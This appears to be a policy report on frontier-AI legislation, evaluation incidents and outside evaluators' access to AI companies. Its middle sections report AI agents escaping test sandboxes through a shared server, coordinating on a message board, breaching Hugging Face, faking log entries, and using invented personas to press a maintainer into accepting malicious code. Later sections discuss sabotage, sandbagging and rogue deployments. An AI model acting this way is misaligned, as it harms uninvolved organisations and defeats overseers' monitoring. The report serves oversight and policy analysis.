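| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Testing | Assess the model for critical harm before release | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Publication | Safety protocol, with redactions | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
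| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

In California, smaller companies above the computing threshold have lighter duties, including a basic report on each new model.

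SB 53 gives legal force to the companies' voluntary policies. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. A court could now decide what a framework requires, which OpenAI decided for itself in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer may still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking SB 53.

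The fines are small. A million dollars is 0.005 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of 20 billion dollars, whereas the European Union can fine companies up to 3 per cent of revenue. A lawsuit would still bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over internal documents, which may deter it more than the fine.

### Who audits the auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California and New York left out of their laws. An auditor can check, for example, whether the company ran the tests promised in its published framework, whether it put in the promised effort, and whether anybody overruled the results. But if the company promises little, it can pass the audit easily. New York City's hiring audits had a precise formula but led to few changes because the law set no pass mark.

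California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and it would have given developers protection in lawsuits over harm that a certified model caused. Developers without a certificate would have faced the ordinary risk of being sued, but no fine. Certifiers could compete for customers by being lenient, so the scheme would have depended heavily on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw licences.

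AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed enrolling AI auditors with the state, setting rules on their independence and giving the public a way to report misconduct. It did not require developers to hire an auditor. A register like this would complement an audit requirement like that of Illinois, which creates demand for auditors, by keeping out the worst of them.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, said at a conference on 1 December 2026 that his colleagues were also considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and against which standard (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His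 point is sound, although CCIA's members would benefit from delay. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, whose work is useful largely because they apply accounting rules that the companies did not write.

### Attempts to override the states

AI companies would prefer one national rulebook. Since 2025 their allies in Washington have tried to override the state laws with federal law, but they had not succeeded by 2 December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 then told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money.

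In July 2026 the FTC invited comments on a draft policy statement under which federal rules would override state AI laws that conflict with them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws without Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). His argument is strong against the president's order, which can direct lawyers to challenge state laws in court but cannot cancel those laws. The commission has a better claim, because federal regulations can override state law where Congress has given an agency that power, but a policy statement is not a regulation.

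Opponents of state AI laws have succeeded through pressure rather than preemption. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Fiefia's bill HB 286 would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. After the bill cleared a House committee without opposition, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", and it then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

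In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly cover these three subjects.

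Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan has since proposed changing the clause so that the federal law sets a minimum standard, overriding only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

A federal floor is easy to apply to deadlines. If the federal law required incident reports within five days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand and California's 15-day deadline would not. A floor is much harder to apply to audits. One state might require an annual audit that checks only whether a company followed its own framework, while the federal law required a deeper audit every two years. A court would have to decide which protects people better, and companies could spend years arguing about it.

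None of the three speakers at the December conference, Fiefia, Schruers and Butler, was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

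## Summer 2026: evaluation runs that reached real systems

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents taking cybersecurity tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI had attacked people and organisations that had no part in the tests. The attacks showed that testing, which lawmakers and companies had come to rely on as a precaution, could itself do damage.

### The breach of Hugging Face

That month OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have had no contact with the internet or with other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so their sandboxes could all reach one internal server that supplied it. The agents used this server to post messages to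 each other and to reach the internet.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows how early the trouble began:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | Around this time a team at OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
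| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the server | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents brought the server down | Staff rebuilt it, closed the known holes and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Agents got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and found leaked Hugging Face passwords | OpenAI did not notice |
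| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research computers | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped ExploitGym and disclosed its role |

Hugging Face therefore disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found that its agents held the stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

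According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who handled the July server failure did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen similar activity in May. They repaired the flaws the agents had used, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for new ones.

### Why hundreds of agents joined in

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with the AI safety group Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

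Many had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken through the intended flaw. A faulty benchmark usually just produces a misleading score, but here the faulty tasks also gave persistent agents a reason to cheat.

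The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI stresses the search for solutions, the explanation Fortune (2026) also gave in July. METR and Redwood think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the secret "flag" for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

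METR's explanation fits the evidence better because it accounts for agents that kept attacking for days after they had the flags. It also implies that hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. OpenAI reports that one paused for this reason, and that another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. A test of a single agent would miss this kind of pressure.

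### What the investigators could not establish

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from the company. They had some 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

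Redwood Research and METR report that the AI readers made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that the readers had lied. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable, because a simple text search for users of the board found almost exactly that many, but the account of the agents' motives depends much more on the AI readers.

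The records were not fully reliable either, because about 7 per cent contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes that investigators found were small experiments, but better ones would be harder to find. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two claims may be about different logs. METR and Redwood published their report before seeing OpenAI's, so they could not address the difference.

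OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to limit the scope to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions. Outsiders have therefore checked the account of the attack itself, but OpenAI is the public's only source on the warnings it missed in May and June.

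### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

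All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and a faulty configuration that neither company had noticed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites an unnamed source with a somewhat different account, who said that the access was there to make the tests realistic and that the companies had not fully agreed on how such tests should run.

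The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
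- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models, but rightly says that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish one. Two of the models did harm because they believed that real systems were part of a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

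Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Somebody who checked 300 random runs would have had about a 1 per cent chance of finding one of the six, so occasional spot checks are unlikely to catch failures this rare.

Irregular found a similar case in which an OpenAI model exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI about it on 29 July. In its account of outside testing, OpenAI (2026) adds that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other developers, which OpenAI does not name.

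### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in late July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

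By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not independent, so these counts don't measure how prone each model is to going out of bounds. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for others to use, and later agents used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left behind.

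AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. By then the activity had gone on for three days. AISI had general security monitoring, but nobody was watching the test as it ran.

### Safety rules for the tests themselves

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and AISI and Irregular stopped the tests involved. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, ended all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and locked away the model's weights. It also delayed its large training runs, and this delay became part of the August pause over Astra.

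OpenAI now runs high-risk tests with no direct or indirect route to the internet, though it provides a store of saved web pages when a task needs one. It also puts several independent barriers around these tests so that a single flaw is not enough for an escape. AISI, which used to allow internet access by default in such tests, now requires staff to justify it in each case. It also checks that tasks are solvable as a safety precaution, where previously this was a matter of good measurement.

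The second precaution is to watch tests while they run. OpenAI's monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI calculates that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. They may do less well against new kinds of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June OpenAI's staff had let the run continue.

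Reporting has changed less. OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour its staff must escalate, and is reviewing how outside testers should notify it of incidents. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users, escaping tests or faking results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For now, companies mostly decide what to disclose, although the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a full account.

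The incidents also weakened the case for testing a finished model shortly before release. OpenAI's research model would never have reached that stage, and its agents were already using the message board during training in May. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had recommended testing at intervals during training. OpenAI now promises to test for misaligned behaviour throughout a model's life, including models it uses only internally.

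Earlier testing also creates a difficulty, because a developer must decide how securely to run a capability test before knowing the result. The developer therefore has to assume that the new model may be considerably better at escaping than the last one.

### Realistic tests and contained tests

AISI had good reason to give its agents internet access, since a human attacker can download tools and look things up. It had accepted the risk with weaker models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

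Capability tests can have most of this realism without a live connection, because evaluators can copy the tools into the sandbox beforehand and build the targets themselves. Neither of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions was necessary for its task. A contained test may still understate what a model could do with information the evaluators did not think to supply, but they can reduce that error by supplying more.

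Propensity is harder to test in a sealed environment, because a model may recognise the simulation and behave well. AISI had never before seen a model attempt social engineering against real people, and no simulation could have shown as convincingly that one would. But neither the maintainer nor Hugging Face had agreed to take part in an experiment. More realistic simulations would help, though Anthropic's cases illustrate that a model used to them has some reason to mistake a real company for a simulated one.

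Clear instructions are the easiest precaution to take. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. That may be true of models that were mistaken about where they were, but instructions don't replace containment. OpenAI's agents had been told to use only the intended flaw, and AISI's prompt had listed the networks that agents could attack.

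The case for live internet access in a hacking test is therefore weak unless someone is watching the run and can stop it at once. Such supervision and several layers of isolation are both expensive, and small outside evaluators may struggle to afford either. More of the riskiest testing may have to take place on the developers' own computers, which is one argument for the embedded evaluators that were introduced later.

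## 2023 to November 2026: outside evaluators gain access inside the companies

When ARC tested GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, it could examine little besides the model's outputs. Outside testers worked under similar limits for most of the next two years. By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were showing some evaluators internal documents and unreleased models. Six people from METR, formerly ARC's evaluation team, had office space and company computers at Anthropic.

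### Why reading a model's outputs was too little

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who see only a model's outputs can miss serious faults and give false reassurance. One reason is that nobody can try every prompt. Suppose corrupted training data has taught a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. A tester who sees only outputs would have to happen to use that phrase to find the fault.

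Testers with access to a model's internals rely less on luck to find its weaknesses. They can calculate how a small change to each part of a prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, change the parts that matter most, and repeat this until the model produces one. They can also train a copy not to refuse, which shows what the model could do for someone who removed its safeguards. Testers who see only outputs often cannot determine whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, so they cannot tell the developer which of the two to rely on.

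Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results, which would help them decide where to look. To prevent leaks, they proposed technical, physical and legal precautions, such as software that runs tests on a model's weights without revealing them, secure rooms on the company's premises, and duties of confidentiality.

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* still described third-party assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Such assessments are useful, but an evaluator who starts from the developer's claims may never examine a danger the developer has overlooked.

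### METR reviews two of Anthropic's arguments

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK's AISI. This makes METR less dependent on developers than a commercial contractor is. But the free computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone was worth about $400,000, and METR could not do this work without the companies' permission.

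In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The report covered nine ways such a model could do damage, including planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting its successors' training data and copying itself out of the company. Anthropic also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations.

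METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on much more than model outputs. Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a review by its internal critics and sample data from its tests. Key employees answered questions in interviews. METR also sent a checklist of assumptions for the company to confirm, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

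METR agreed that the risk was low, but its main objection was that a model might act on bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything suspicious in its reasoning, particularly if its training had discouraged it from expressing such thoughts. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would have little reason to appear weak, because a weak model gets fewer responsibilities and so fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that such a model might hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity, so that researchers would misjudge the trend in capabilities. It still thought hidden scheming unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, though that reason weakens as models become more capable.

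The review also improved Anthropic's report. A draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues in the draft. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance, because the missing details could have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

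METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by about 19 per cent.

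One answer can matter a great deal in a small survey. Suppose 20 randomly chosen researchers say whether the model could do their job, and all 20 say no. By the calculation used earlier for failed attacks, up to 14 per cent of the company's researchers could still think it can. If one of those 20 noes was actually a missing answer, and that person would have said yes, the limit rises to about 22 per cent.

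The coarse questions could also miss a large speedup, because all 20 researchers could truthfully say that the model cannot replace them even if it has doubled their speed. METR found the same gap in Anthropic's wider argument, which overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had considered only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. The evaluations are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it.

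METR also examined the changes Anthropic planned in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report still relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### Means, motive and opportunity

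Both reviews began with an argument that Anthropic had written. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a different plan, in which METR would assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry. These assessments would cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, which pre-release tests can miss.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential details it could disclose, and published its overall findings that May.

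METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) asks whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorts the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions are the agents able to take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite the company's safeguards?

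An agent might, for example, be able to launch copies of itself on the company's computers. If it never tried, or if monitors caught it immediately, there would be no rogue deployment. A company can therefore lower the risk by improving its monitoring, even if it cannot make its models less capable or be sure of their motives.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The warning looks well judged, since agents took control of part of OpenAI's research computers in July.

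The companies received a draft of the report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. However, any company could have left the pilot without public notice at any time before it approved its confidential information for publication. The company with the most worrying results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so readers can't treat the four participants as typical of the industry. They also can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left.

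METR openly acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. Omitting claims that are hard to defend is ordinary caution, but the lack of comparisons is a bigger loss because a customer or regulator would want to know which company's agents were the least well monitored.

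### From escorted visits to employee-like access

OpenAI tried a more intrusive arrangement that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the computers it issued them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose that it had done so.

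On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and promised to admit independent evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day and spoke of "employee-like access". According to a Reuters account in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that a report could reveal trade secrets. One source said that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

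Anthropic published its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders with deep access to share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company offers three tiers of access. OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The four can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

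| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction | Staff and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | Covered by the approval | Staff not reported; one chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | No approval needed | Evaluators may dispute redactions publicly | Not reported |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute redactions publicly | Six people; duration not reported |
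| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Agreed questions, models and periods; approved employees | Two reports | Confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential material | Not reported |
| OpenAI, METR | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | Findings after redaction | Confidential material | Not reported |
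| OpenAI, Transluce | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Findings after redaction | Confidential material | Staff not reported; further study planned for 2027 |

Even METR's team at Anthropic is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, but it can publish conclusions about risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic having a veto. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) presents the veto in its headline as the power that Anthropic gave up. By contrast, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

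At OpenAI, each organisation examines its own subject. Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

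*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule about conversations in Apollo's terms. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently, perhaps from logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned a monitor.

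METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI and METR were still discussing a second assessment, of whether OpenAI's monitors recognise such behaviour. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient, and in 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether to release a model. The 2027 study could be the most valuable of these projects for policy, because developers have seldom let outsiders see how they use test results to make decisions.

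### How fast Anthropic is accelerating

The best example so far of what deep access can reveal is a separate project that Anthropic and METR began before the embedded team arrived. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before companies and governments are ready.

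Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team worked from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and had internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores included those of three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

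METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and thought AI was responsible for most of it.

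The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

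In informal polls and interviews, staff gave a far higher figure: those who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR had distrusted this kind of self-report in May, but the figure could be accurate and still produce only a doubling. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls to (1 − *f*) + *f*/12 of what it was. This equals one half when *f* is 6/11, or about 55 per cent. The overall pace then depends mostly on the other 45 per cent, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

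Human researchers still controlled the work, and METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone. The researchers' remaining share of the work may shrink, because METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Nobody outside the company could have reached these conclusions by testing released products. Mowshowitz notes in a second post on the subject, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to him, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

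The access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its reviewer. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

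The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The gap may matter for the company's own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

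Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though it let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap" and so increase the risks that worry METR. He also admitted that the information was commercially sensitive, and promised a report within weeks on how Anthropic measured up to its own policy.

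The argument is good for technical methods that another company could copy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The argument is weaker there, because legislators need to know whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Anthropic could let a government institute such as AISI read the full version and publish whether it agrees with METR. The agreement for this assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but its October terms for METR's embedded team allow only narrowly defined redactions, so later reports may be more complete.

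### Can evaluators be independent of their hosts?

A company that admits evaluators voluntarily also chooses them. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets this standard fairly well. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a less clear case. Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Accenture has annual revenue of roughly 70 billion dollars, so it hardly depends on Anthropic, but few consultants would want to upset so large a partner.

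Critics compare this to accounting, where firms once earned large consulting fees from the companies they audited. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress barred auditors from selling most such services to listed companies they audit, but no similar rule exists for AI evaluators.

According to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its work will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults during training, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. The work may well make models safer, which is a good reason to do it, but the public should not mistake it for an audit.

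METR's need for good relations is a subtler problem, because it affects what METR asks for and how hard it argues. The published record shows that this influence has limits. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in May, and in November, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR said the company had understated its acceleration. An evaluator too close to the company would probably have avoided both criticisms. A company can still refuse the next request for access, and outsiders would seldom hear of it.

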